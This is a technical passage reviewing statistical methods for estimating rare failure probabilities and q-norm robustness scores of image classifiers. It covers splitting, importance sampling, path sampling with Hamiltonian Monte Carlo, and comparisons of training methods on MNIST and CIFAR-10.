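The first level estimates the quantile at ρ = 0.1, the second at 0.01, the third at 0.001, and so on. If the loss itself is the measure of damage, one run gives loss quantiles at all of these tail masses. In the log-linear example with independent noise, the first four levels would be about 0.00057, 0.00064, 0.00069 and 0.00074.

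CVaR is an average of quantiles, so it can be estimated by averaging the quantile estimates. For CVaR at ρ = 0.01, 90% of the weight falls on tail masses between 0.001 and 0.01, 9% on those between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on. Using the lower level in each interval gives 0.00064 and using the upper level gives 0.00070. The true CVaR is 0.00066. The average loss of the population after two rounds estimates the same CVaR more directly, because that population represents the worst 1% of perturbations.

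When the label difference d is the measure, the levels still bound the cross-entropy on an input that the network classifies correctly when clean. For ten classes, the cross-entropy lies between log(1 + e^d) and log(1 + 9e^d).

### Splitting against plain sampling

Webb and colleagues say the number of network runs is proportional to N × M × K, where K is the number of levels. If a tenth of the population survives each level, the estimate of that fraction has a relative variance of 9/N, and these variances add up to 9K/N if the levels are independent. A relative error of 10% then requires a population of N = 900 × K and about 900 × K² × M network runs. This is optimistic because the copies remain somewhat correlated in practice.

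| Failure probability | Plain draws | Splitting, M = 1,000 | Splitting, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 8 million | 0.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 73 million | 7.3 million |

At a failure probability of one in a million, splitting with 1,000 moves reduces computation only threefold compared with plain sampling. Plain sampling takes less computation at any failure probability above about three in a million, or above about six in 100,000 if 100 moves are enough. Quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 therefore doesn't need splitting. But at one in a billion, splitting reduces computation more than a thousandfold.

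Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found a violation for all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of them. Both methods correctly gave zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. The estimates agreed wherever plain sampling found enough violations to be reliable.

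Keeping a quarter or a half of the population in each round, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for the rarer violations. In theory a larger share should reduce the variance, but it also means more rounds in which errors from imperfect mixing can build up. Longer random walks reduced the bias. Varying the population size between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

The number of moves needed grows with the number of inputs. For single images under uniform noise, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST (784-pixel handwritten digits), and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more moves for comparable accuracy. Webb and colleagues also tried a network with two million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Memory limited them to a population of 300, but the estimates still agreed with those from five million plain draws and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an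 hour.

They then tracked an MNIST network through 100 epochs of a defense that trains against a provable bound on the worst-case loss, for perturbations of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On 50 test images, failures at size 0.1 were already very rare before this training. The training reduced failures at size 0.2. At size 0.3, failures became more common again after about 20 epochs, so the best stopping point depends on the perturbation size.

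### Replacing one perturbation at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant called Last Particle, which discards only the least damaging perturbation in each round and replaces it with a copy of another one, moved by t random steps. With N perturbations, each round multiplies the remaining probability by about 1 − 1/N. The method stops once every perturbation in the population is a failure. If each replacement were drawn independently from the perturbations more damaging than the one discarded, the number of rounds would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N × log(1/p).

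This distribution gives an exact test. The user picks a critical probability p and a significance level, and the method certifies the input if the population still contains a harmless perturbation after a set number of rounds. For p = 10⁻³⁰ and a significance level of 1%, a population of two requires 167 rounds. At 40 steps per round, that is fewer than 7,000 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need about 5 × 10³⁰. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, rather than with 1/p as in plain sampling.

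Tit and colleagues report that their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues. Most of this gap comes from the settings. Tit and colleagues use two perturbations and about 50 steps, while Webb and colleagues use roughly 1,000 of each. The smaller settings are better suited to a test than to an estimate. At p = 10⁻⁶, a population of two typically gives an estimate about 200 times too low. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 1,400 perturbations and, at 40 steps per round, 770,000 runs of the network. Splitting that keeps the worst tenth in each round would take 1.3 million runs with the same number of steps, so the advantage for estimation is less than twofold.

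Their largest test used ImageNet photographs, with 100 correctly classified images for each of two networks and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Size of box (ε) | MobileNet certified | ResNet50 certified | Average runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71% | 81% | 1,388 and 1,537 |
| 0.03 | 64% | 71% | 1,274 and 1,434 |
| 0.06 | 50% | 59% | 1,037 and 1,160 |

Larger boxes take fewer runs because failures are more common in them, so the whole population reaches the failure region sooner. ResNet50 leads at every size, but with 100 images each its lead is only 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors.

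On MNIST, with a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵, the method certified 85% of images at ε = 0.1. A formal verifier certified 22%; it never certifies wrongly but leaves many robust images uncertified. The true share of images without any damaging perturbation is between 22% and 85%, provided that the sampling missed no common failures.

A third test suggests that Last Particle sometimes does miss failure regions. Tit and colleagues checked 225 combinations of network and safety property from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, against a complete verifier. Last Particle certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe and settled 6 on which the verifier gave no answer. It also certified 9 of the 112 cases that the verifier had rejected, and ten repetitions gave the same result. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to setting the critical probability too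 high, but it was already 10⁻⁵⁰. The networks have only five inputs, so a failure region that small would be about the size of a box whose sides are a ten-billionth of the allowed ranges. It seems more likely that the random walks never reached some larger region.

### Missed failure regions

Splitting, which engineers call subset simulation, can give a wrong estimate when failures lie in several separate regions, because the random walks can get trapped in one part of the space. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes this weakness and addresses it by choosing each intermediate region to keep perturbations in several directions.

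A small population makes trapping more likely. Suppose the worst 1% of perturbations form two separate regions, and only the smaller one, which has 1% of their combined probability, leads to failures. After two rounds, a population of 10,000 would have about 100 members in the smaller region, while a population of two would have none there 98% of the time. In that case, the input would wrongly pass as safe if the walks could not cross between the regions.

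Webb and colleagues suggested using the network's gradient to guide the moves, as did Tit and colleagues, who developed such estimators in 2023. In their work on non-parametric robustness, Wang and colleagues describe these estimators as more efficient than the original splitting method. However, they can't treat the network as a black box, because the gradient depends on its weights.

Importance sampling relies more heavily on knowledge of the network. It draws from a different distribution that produces many failures, then weights each draw by the ratio of its probability density under the original distribution to its density under the new one. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the network fails beyond a flat boundary 4.75 standard deviations away, so the failure probability is one in a million. Centering the noise on the nearest boundary point makes about half of the draws fail, and about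 540 draws then give a relative error of 10%.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use an adversarial attack to find a suitable center. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

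Bai and colleagues warn that a second failure region can ruin the estimate. If the example had another boundary at the same distance on the opposite side, the true failure probability would be two in a million. Draws centered on the first boundary would reach the second with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so the estimate would almost always be half the true value, with a misleadingly small spread. For networks built from linear pieces, they use integer programming to search for the most probable point of every failure region, then sample around all of these points.

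### Splitting with a learned measure of damage

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) change splitting to set its levels by how close new perturbations are to known failures. They measure this closeness in the feature space of an encoder trained to separate failing perturbations from harmless ones. On 100 MNIST images, a million plain draws per image gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. The five versions of SCARCE gave estimates within half a percent of this, while an existing splitting program gave 0.0096 and reported failures for 70 images on which plain sampling had found none.

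Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the overestimate to that program's settings. They are probably right, since Webb and colleagues' estimates closely matched plain sampling. The new method also takes many runs of the network for failures this common. It took 660,000 to 715,000 per image, compared with 447,000 for the existing program, whereas about 25,000 plain draws give a relative error of 10% at a probability of 0.004. Its encoder also needs examples of failures to train on, which are hard to collect when failures are too rare for plain sampling.

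SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times the true failure probability. This gives a lower bound on that probability, but showing that a network is safe requires an upper bound.

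## Estimating the q-norm by path sampling

Plain sampling fails at large q because the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest loss drawn, so Rice and colleagues use path sampling. They start from random noise, gradually move the perturbation toward higher losses, and compute the score from the losses along the way.

### From the q-norm to a geometric mean

Let μ(δ) be the density of the perturbation distribution, and multiply it by the loss raised to a power t:

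ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^t × μ(δ)

This is an unnormalized density, meaning it is never negative but its integral need not be 1. Dividing it by its integral, the normalizing constant z(t) = E[L^t], gives a probability distribution p(t). At t = 0, p(t) is the original noise distribution, and as t grows, it puts more probability on perturbations with high losses. Since z(q) = S(q)^q, an estimate of z(q) also gives an estimate of the q-norm S(q).

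The derivation has four steps:

1. The derivative of L^t with respect to t is L^t × log L, so the derivative of log z(t) is E[L^t × log L]/E[L^t].
2. This ratio is the mean of log L when δ comes from p(t), written E_t[log L].
3. Integrating from t = 0 to t = q gives log z(q) − log z(0). The second term is zero, because z(0) = 1.
4. Since log z(q) = q × log S(q), dividing by q gives

log S(q) = (1/q) × ∫ E_t[log L] dt, for t from 0 to q

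The log of the score is therefore the average of a curve, the mean log loss under p(t), between t = 0 and t = q. Rice and colleagues take m equally spaced values of t, including both 0 and q, draw one perturbation from p(t) for each, and average the logs of the m losses. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the losses:

estimate = (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_m)^(1/m)

The power q no longer appears in the formula and only determines how far t runs. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, consider this a key advantage of the method, because averages of logs are usually more stable than averages of ratios. They named path sampling, but physicists had long used the same identity, called thermodynamic integration, to compute differences in free energy. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) traces it to work by Kirkwood in 1935.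 In the physical analogy, t is an inverse temperature, so raising t cools the system.

A single run also gives the score for every smaller q. For example, the average of the curve up to t = 5 gives log S(5). Gelman and Meng make this point about normalizing constants in general.

Taking the logarithm is a problem when a loss is zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. This rules out the zero-one loss, whose powers are all equal for t > 0, so p(t) would jump from ordinary noise at t = 0 to failures only for any t > 0, with no path between them. Cross-entropy is never exactly zero in theory, but in single precision it rounds to zero once the correct label's logit leads by about 17. A confident network can reach that lead on an easy image, so the program should compute the logarithm of the loss in a way that avoids the rounding.

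### The spacing of t

Classifier A shows how the curve behaves. Its loss is 0.1 with probability 0.989, 2 with probability 0.01 and 8 with probability 0.001.

| t | Probability of the loss of 8 under p(t) | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −2.27 |
| 1 | 6.3% | −1.55 |
| 2 | 56% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 96% | 2.03 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.07 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.08 |

Suppose we know the mean log loss exactly at t = 0, 1, …, 10, so there is no sampling error. The plain average of the eleven values is 1.25, which gives a score of 3.49 at q = 10, while the true score is 4.01. The plain average is too low because it gives the two end values full weight, although each represents only half an interval. The trapezoid rule gives them half weight and yields 4.00. With 101 values of t instead of eleven, the plain average still gives only 3.95.

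*Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (Friel, Hurn and Wyse, 2012) uses the fact that the slope of this curve at t equals the variance of log L under p(t). A variance can't be negative, so the curve never falls. Taking the left-hand value in every interval therefore underestimates the result, and taking the right-hand value overestimates it. The error due to spacing is at most the gap between these two estimates.

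| Method for A at q = 10, with exact expectations | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plain average, 11 equally spaced values | 3.49 |
| Trapezoid rule, same values | 4.00 |
| Left-hand values | 3.22 |
| Right-hand values | 4.97 |
| Trapezoid rule, t = 0, 5 and 10 only | 2.68 |
| Trapezoid rule, 11 values packed toward zero | 3.84 |
| True score | 4.01 |

The values packed toward zero follow a rule that works well in Bayesian statistics, t = q × (i/10)⁵ for i from 0 to 10. In those problems the curve is usually steepest near t = 0. A's curve is almost flat there and steepest between 1 and 2, so the rule wastes half of its values. *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison* (2013) more generally advises placing more values where the curve is steepest, but that location is unknown before sampling. *Estimating the evidence* (2011) regards the choice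 of these values as a possible weakness of the method. Friel and colleagues propose choosing them one at a time, always splitting the interval where the left-hand and right-hand results differ most.

They also correct the trapezoid rule with the variances, which the same samples provide. With ten steps on a regression problem whose answer is known, this reduced the average error in the log of the normalizing constant from −0.66 to 0.10. The correction barely helps for A, because with equal spacing the correction terms cancel except at the two ends, where A's curve is nearly flat.

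Path sampling errors matter less for the q-norm than in most applications, because taking the q-th root shrinks them. If the estimate of z(q) is wrong by a factor of two, the score is wrong by 7% at q = 10 and 0.7% at q = 100.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Path sampling requires drawing perturbations from p(t). MCMC can do this without computing the normalizing constant z(t), because it uses only the ratio of the densities at two points, and z(t) cancels in that ratio. For pixel noise, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients to propose new points.

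Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains the idea with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the perturbation δ, and the height of the surface is its potential energy:

U(δ) = −t × log ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − log μ(δ)

The loss is high in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum v, with one component per coordinate, and a kinetic energy K(v) = ‖v‖²/(2σ²). Sliding downhill turns potential energy U into kinetic energy, while the total H = U + K stays the same. To draw a new perturbation, the algorithm gives the puck a random push, with each component of v normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and lets it slide for a while.

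A computer has to simulate the slide in small steps of size α. With uniform noise, each leapfrog step does the following:

1. Add (α/2) × t × the gradient of log ℓ to the momentum.
2. Add α × v/σ² to the perturbation.
3. Add (α/2) × t × the gradient of log ℓ at the new position to the momentum.

After, say, ten leapfrog steps, the algorithm computes the change ΔH in the total energy H. It accepts the new perturbation with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)) and otherwise keeps the old one. An exact simulation would leave H unchanged, so the algorithm would always accept the new perturbation. The test corrects for the error caused by finite steps, and it needs no further adjustment because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume.

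An ordinary random walk keeps changing direction, so ten steps typically take it only about three step lengths from its start. The puck keeps roughly the same direction and can cover nearly ten. The gradient of the log of the loss also remains useful when the classifier is confidently right. The gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes there, but its log is close to minus the margin, so the gradient of the log is as large as that of the margin.

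The puck must stay inside the box of allowed perturbations. If a step takes a coordinate past ε, the algorithm reflects it to 2ε minus its value and reverses that component of the momentum. With ε = 0.03, a coordinate that would land on 0.034 ends up at 0.026. After a long step, the reflected coordinate can lie past the opposite wall, so *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* prescribes repeating the reflection until the coordinate is inside. At t = 0 with uniform noise there is no slope, so the puck travels in straight lines and bounces off the walls. Afshar and Domke (2015) prove in *Reflection, Refraction, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that such reflections preserve the correct distribution when the walls are flat, as those of a box are.

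Rice and colleagues' printed formula for H has two errors. First, it adds log μ(δ) instead of subtracting it. This is harmless for uniform noise, whose density is constant inside the box, but with Gaussian noise it would favor perturbations far from the input. Gaussian noise also requires the gradient of log μ in the momentum steps, which their version for uniform noise omits. Second, the formula lacks the factor ½ in the kinetic energy, although the definition just before it includes it. A program that copied this second error into the acceptance test would work badly even for uniform noise. When the loss doubles at t = 10, the potential energy falls by 10 × log 2 and the kinetic energy rises by the same amount. Counting the kinetic energy twice would make ΔH equal to 10 × log 2, and the test would accept this useful move with probability 1/1,024.

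Many networks also have kinks because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU* (2024) shows that for such networks, except from a small set of starting points, the error of the leapfrog simulation is proportional to the step size, rather than to its square as for smooth functions. That analysis concerns sampling a network's weights, but a ReLU network also has kinks as a function of its input, so the same problem probably arises here. The acceptance test keeps the target distribution correct, but the larger error means smaller steps or more rejections.

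### Random-walk Metropolis for rotations and crops

For flips, rotations, scalings and crops, Rice and colleagues don't use the gradient with respect to the transformation. They use random-walk Metropolis instead, which proposes a random change and accepts it with probability

min(1, (new loss/old loss)^t)

This is the rule for uniform noise and symmetric proposals. At t = 0 it accepts every proposal within the allowed range. It accepts a proposal that halves the loss with probability 1/2 at t = 1 and 1/1,024 at t = 10.

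Their proposals flip the image with probability one half, change the rotation by a normally distributed angle with a scale parameter of 5, and change the crop in each direction by a normally distributed amount with a parameter of 2, rounded to whole pixels. At each value of t, the sampler makes 20 moves and keeps only the last perturbation.

The paper compares path sampling with plain sampling at m = 500 for both. But path sampling makes 20 moves at each of 500 values of t, so it needs about 10,000 network runs per image, while plain sampling needs 500. With so few parameters, 10,000 plain draws might give similar estimates. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from path sampling rather than the extra computation.

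### Convergence at q = 1 and q = 100

For pixel noise, Rice and colleagues did plot both estimates against the number of iterations, up to 5,000, using a single batch of CIFAR-10 images and a network with standard training. One iteration is a random draw for plain sampling and a leapfrog step for path sampling, which takes ten leapfrog steps for each value of t.

At q = 1, plain sampling and path sampling converged to the same value after a similar number of iterations. At q = 100, their estimates quickly diverged, with path sampling much higher. Over the whole test set, with 500 iterations per image, plain sampling gave an estimate of 1.15 for such a network at q = 100, and path sampling gave 2.72.

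A plain draw requires only a forward pass through the network, but a leapfrog step also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient, which typically takes about twice as long. Plain sampling could therefore use about three times as many draws in the same time. This would change little at q = 100, because extra draws help only by raising the largest loss drawn, which rises very slowly with the number of draws when the noise is high-dimensional.

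The gap is real in the log-linear example with independent noise. At q = 1,000, the true score is 0.035, but a million plain draws would give about 0.0008. Using exact expectations at only eleven equally spaced values of t, the plain average gives 0.032 and the trapezoid rule gives 0.034.

Classifier A is a harder case because its losses don't rise gradually toward 8. A sampler that proposes fresh random noise would need 1,000 proposals on average to first hit the loss of 8, the same as plain sampling. If it never hit that loss, the estimate at q = 10 would tend to 1.26 instead of 4.01. So path sampling reduces the computation only if the losses in between lead the chain toward the damaging perturbations.

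Even then, the chain needs time to adapt as t increases. With 50 values of t and q = 1,000, t rises by about 20 between perturbations, and the chain has only one trajectory of ten leapfrog steps to adapt. The step size and σ also need careful tuning, as Rice and colleagues acknowledge. The method requires 500 gradients per image for each setting of q, or five million for a test set of 10,000 images. For this reason, Robey and colleagues object that the q-norm can't be computed efficiently during training.

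### Is a higher estimate a better one?

Rice and colleagues call the path-sampling estimates "more accurate (i.e. higher)". They give no argument that higher estimates are more accurate, and several errors affect the estimate in different directions.

The first is lag. When t rises, the chain takes a while to adjust, so its perturbations still come from roughly the distribution for a slightly smaller t, where losses are lower. Lartillot and Philippe (2006), in *Computing Bayes Factors Using Thermodynamic Integration*, call this "thermic lag" and point out that the error reverses when t runs down from its highest value to zero. Suppose the chain for A is always one step behind at t = 0, 1, …, 10. By the trapezoid rule, the upward run would give 2.59 and the downward run 5.96, while the true score is 4.01. A rule that prefers higher estimates would choose the downward run, which is further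 from the true score.

A chain that misses a region of high losses also gives too low an estimate. But a faulty sampler that left out the acceptance test and simply climbed the gradient would reach high losses at small t and overstate the score, perhaps by a lot.

Gelman and Meng show that path sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the log of the normalizing constant if t is random and the draws come from the correct distributions. Exponentiating this noisy estimate makes the score too high on average, by Jensen's inequality. If the error in the log is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average score is too high by a factor of e^(s²/2), which is 1.13 for s = 0.5 and 1.65 for s = 1. For A at q = 10, with one independent draw at each of eleven values of t, s is about 0.18 and the factor is 1.02.

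The spacing of t can make the estimate too high or too low. At q = 2, A's curve bends upward, and the plain average over t = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.42 even with exact expectations, compared with a true score of 0.34. The estimate of Rice and colleagues is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

A small change turns it into a lower bound on average. Leave out the last loss, the one at t = q, and take the geometric mean G of the other m − 1. If t runs upward in equal steps, G^q is exactly the weight that another method, annealed importance sampling, assigns to the run:

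G^q = L₁^s × L₂^s × … × L_(m−1)^s, where s = q/(m − 1) is the step in t

The mean of this weight over many runs is exactly E[L^q], even if the chain lags behind its target density. Perturbations drawn from the original noise, each weighted by L₁^s, represent the unnormalized density at t = s. An MCMC move that preserves p(s) changes the perturbations, but with their weights they still represent that density. Multiplying each weight by L₂^s then takes them to t = 2s, and repeating these two steps takes them to t = q. The average weight is then z(q), which equals E[L^q].

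Since the q-th root is concave, G is at most S(q) on average. By Markov's inequality, G exceeds the true score by a factor of k or more with probability at most k^(−q). At q = 100, an overestimate of 10% or more has probability below one in 13,000. The same bound holds for plain sampling, because its average of L^q is also unbiased. The omitted loss matters little when m is large. For example, including an omitted loss of ten times G would raise an estimate from 50 values by less than 5%.

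The rule is therefore sound where Rice and colleagues mainly rely on it, at q = 100 and 1,000 with upward runs, if the sampler works correctly. It is weaker at q = 10, where the probability of a 50% overestimate can be as high as 1.7%. The rule also does not measure how far the higher estimate still is below the true score. This matters for comparing classifiers, because one may get a lower estimate only because its high-loss regions are harder for the chain to reach.

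### Checks

Running t in both directions reveals lag. Lartillot and Philippe compared two models of protein evolution on sequences from 30 species of bacteria. With a fast schedule, the upward run gave a log ratio of normalizing constants between 307 and 368, and the downward run gave one between 393 and 473. A schedule 1,000 times slower gave 384 to 390 upward and 382 to 388 downward. But a downward run needs a good starting point at t = q. If it starts where the upward run ended, both may stay in the same region and give the same wrong answer.

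Running several chains from different random starts can reveal such regions, and at least one chain should start from the perturbation that an attack such as PGD finds. If this chain stays at much higher losses than the others at t = q, the others have probably missed a region. A high loss from the attack alone is weaker evidence, because the region around it may be too small to affect the score at that q. If a chain reaches a higher loss than the attack did, the attack was too weak.

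Doubling the number of values of t checks whether they are close enough together, and doubling the number of moves at each value checks whether the chain has run long enough. Plots of the chain can miss this second problem. In one of Friel and colleagues' examples, one method's average error in the log of the normalizing constant was about 0.1 with 10,000 moves at each of 100 values of t and 0.02 with 100,000 moves, yet the plots of the shorter chains had shown no sign of a problem.

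Comparing the result with plain sampling at q = 1 is a useful test of the program, but it covers only small values of t, where sampling is easiest. The log-linear example can test larger values. One replaces the network's loss with a function whose log is linear in the 3,072 coordinates, runs the same sampler with the same settings, and compares the result with the exact formula. A sampler that fails this test is unlikely to work on a network.

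There is also a lower bound that needs no MCMC. It follows from the earlier formula in which an adversary pays for changing the perturbation distribution P. For any other distribution Q,

log S(q) ≥ mean of log L under Q − KL(Q‖P)/q

One choice of Q is uniform noise in which every coordinate stays on the attacker's side of zero. This halves the range of each of the 3,072 coordinates, so the divergence is 3,072 × log 2, or 2,129. In the log-linear example at q = 1,000, the mean log loss under Q is 5 above that of the clean input and the penalty is 2.1, so the bound is 0.0088. This is a quarter of the true score, but eleven times the estimate from a million plain draws. For a network, the user can estimate the mean log loss from a few hundred draws. Any path sampling estimate clearly below the bound is wrong. At q = 100 the penalty is ten times larger, which makes this choice of Q useless.

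### Other estimators of normalizing constants

Annealed importance sampling averages the weights G^q over many runs and takes the q-th root only at the end. Rice and colleagues mention it as an alternative but don't test it. Unlike path sampling, it converges to the true score as the number of runs grows, even if each run is too fast for the chain to stay near equilibrium. But with fast runs, a few huge weights dominate the average. In the extreme case, t jumps from 0 to q in one step and the weight is L^q for a random draw, so the method reduces to plain sampling. The same amount of computation can therefore go into one slow run, using its geometric mean as the estimate, or into many fast runs whose weights are averaged.

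A related method, stepping-stone sampling, draws many perturbations at each value of t and estimates the ratio of each normalizing constant to the one before. The ratio z(t + s)/z(t) is the mean of L^s under p(t), and multiplying all the ratios gives z(q). The method doesn't approximate an integral, so with exact expectations it would give A's score of 4.01 at any spacing. Friel and colleagues compared the two methods on a diabetes dataset. With ten steps, path sampling with the standard trapezoid rule underestimated the log of the constant by 3.7 on average, and stepping-stone sampling by 0.02. With 100 steps, both errors were below 0.03. Stepping-stone sampling was more sensitive to chains that had not converged, and it produced the hidden error of 0.1. Both methods can use the same perturbations, so a user who keeps several at each t can compute both estimates and compare them.

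Bridge sampling, which *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity* introduced to statisticians in 1996, uses draws from both ends of the path and a distribution between them. With p(q/2) as the bridge, the identity is

E[L^q] = E[L^(q/2)] / E_q[L^(−q/2)]

The numerator averages over ordinary noise and the denominator over p(q). The largest losses count less in the numerator than in plain sampling, because they are raised to only half the power. Gelman and Meng cite experiments in which bridge sampling reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5 to 30 compared with using the same number of draws from one end. But 500 ordinary draws for A will probably still miss the loss of 8, and the numerator is then far too low. If the two ends are this far apart, more bridges are needed, and Gelman and Meng show that path sampling is the limit of using infinitely many.

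They also show that the path formed by multiplying the density by L^t is generally not the most efficient. The most efficient path depends on the unknown constant, so it's of little direct use. Yao, Cademartori and colleagues (2020) instead adjust the path in rounds, closing the gaps between the starting distribution and the target, in *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions*. They developed the method for distributions with several separate peaks, where importance sampling can require many rounds of tuning. A network with several separate high-loss regions around an image presents the same difficulty.

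Lartillot and Philippe showed how much these choices can matter by estimating the mean of a sharply peaked function under Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions. The logarithm of that mean is known to be −230.8.

| Estimate of the log of the mean | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −3,036 | −2,353 |
| Harmonic mean | −68 | −78 |
| Path sampling | −230.9 | −230.8 |

The harmonic mean uses samples only from the far end of the path. Its estimate here is by far the highest, and it is too high by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰. Path sampling comes very close to the true value even with 1,000 samples, but Lartillot and Philippe could draw independent samples from the exact distribution at every t, whereas for a neural network the samples have to come from the Markov chain.

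## Rankings by the q-norm

Rice and colleagues used plain sampling and path sampling to compare standard training, noise augmentation and adversarial training. Their perturbations were uniform noise on a box, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 0.03 for CIFAR-10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Both estimators used the same number of iterations per image. On MNIST, plain sampling used 2,000 random draws, and path sampling used 100 values of t with 20 leapfrog steps each. On CIFAR-10, plain sampling used 500 draws, and path sampling used 50 values of t with ten steps each. The last column of the table gives the average loss PGD reached, with 100 steps on MNIST and 50 steps with ten restarts on CIFAR-10. The other columns are path-sampling estimates.

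| Dataset | Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise augmentation | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| MNIST | Standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST | Noise augmentation | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
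| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 upward. On MNIST, it ranks second at q = 1 and first from q = 10 upward. Noise augmentation beats standard training at every q on both datasets, so only the position of adversarial training relative to the other two changes with q.

That network's score on CIFAR-10 rises by only 1.4% between q = 1 and q = 100, while the score for standard training rises sixfold. But the network's loss on ordinary perturbations is high. Its mean loss of 0.733 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% on the correct label, compared with 67% for noise augmentation.

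The q-norm moves continuously from the mean to the worst case as q increases, so if one network has the lower mean loss and another has the lower worst-case loss, their ranking must switch at some q. Interpolating between the measured scores on CIFAR-10 suggests that adversarial training overtakes standard training at a q between about 5 and 8, and overtakes noise augmentation at a q between about 15 and 40, depending on the shape assumed for the curves. A failure with a probability of one in 30,000 is enough to raise the score to half of that failure's loss at q = 15, as is one with a probability of one in a trillion at q = 40.

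The CIFAR-10 order at q = 10 (noise augmentation, adversarial, standard) is the only one in the table that matches neither the order by mean loss nor the order under attack. From q = 10 on MNIST and from q = 100 on CIFAR-10, the order is the same as under attack, so PGD would give the ranking at these settings without path sampling.

### The effect of the estimator

By plain sampling, noise augmentation still leads adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at q = 100 and q = 1,000.

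| Training (CIFAR-10) | q = 10, plain | q = 10, path | q = 100, plain | q = 100, path | q = 1,000, plain | q = 1,000, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.787 | 0.841 | 1.153 | 2.718 | 1.216 | 4.991 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.717 | 1.490 | 0.756 | 3.140 |
| Adversarial | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

At q = 100, the two estimators agree on the adversarially trained network, but plain sampling gives the noise-augmented network less than half the score that path sampling does. Plain sampling thus makes the network whose large losses are rare look better than it is. At q = 1,000, the plain-sampling scores that determine the ranking differ by only 0.005. With somewhat more than 500 draws, the noise-augmented network's largest drawn loss would probably rise enough to reverse the order.

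The path-sampling order is almost certainly right. An upward run at q = 100 or more rarely overstates the score by much, so the noise-augmented network's true scores are probably at least about 1.5 at q = 100 and 3.1 at q = 1,000. A poorly mixing chain could have missed high losses of the adversarially trained network, but no q-norm score can exceed the maximum loss, and PGD with ten restarts raised that network's average loss only to 1.411. For the order to be wrong at q = 1,000, PGD would have to have found less than half of the maximum loss. The margin is smaller at q = 100, but the adversarially trained network's true score would also have to be implausibly close to the maximum.

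On MNIST the two estimators give the same ranking at every q, even though their scores for standard training at q = 1,000 differ by a factor of 17 (0.268 and 4.456). Path sampling does not always give the higher estimate. For the adversarially trained network at q = 10, it gives 0.048 and plain sampling gives 0.051, so plain sampling's estimate is better by Rice and colleagues' rule that higher estimates are better.

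### The gap between q = 1,000 and the attack

Even at q = 1,000, the score for standard training on CIFAR-10 is 4.99, while PGD reached a loss of 18.14. The ratio of attack loss to score is 3.6 for standard training, 4.5 for noise augmentation and 1.8 for adversarial training.

Much of this gap may be real. If we treat the averages as if they belonged to a single image, Markov's inequality implies that a score of 4.99 at q = 1,000 limits the probability of a loss of 18.1 or more to at most (4.99/18.1)^1,000, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. In 3,072 dimensions, a box that spans 66% of the allowed range in every coordinate has roughly that share of the full volume. A network could therefore have a loss of 18 throughout such a box and still score only about 5.

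The estimate is probably also too low, because t rises so fast at this setting that the chain lags behind. Longer runs would show how much this matters, but the published convergence plots stop at q = 100.

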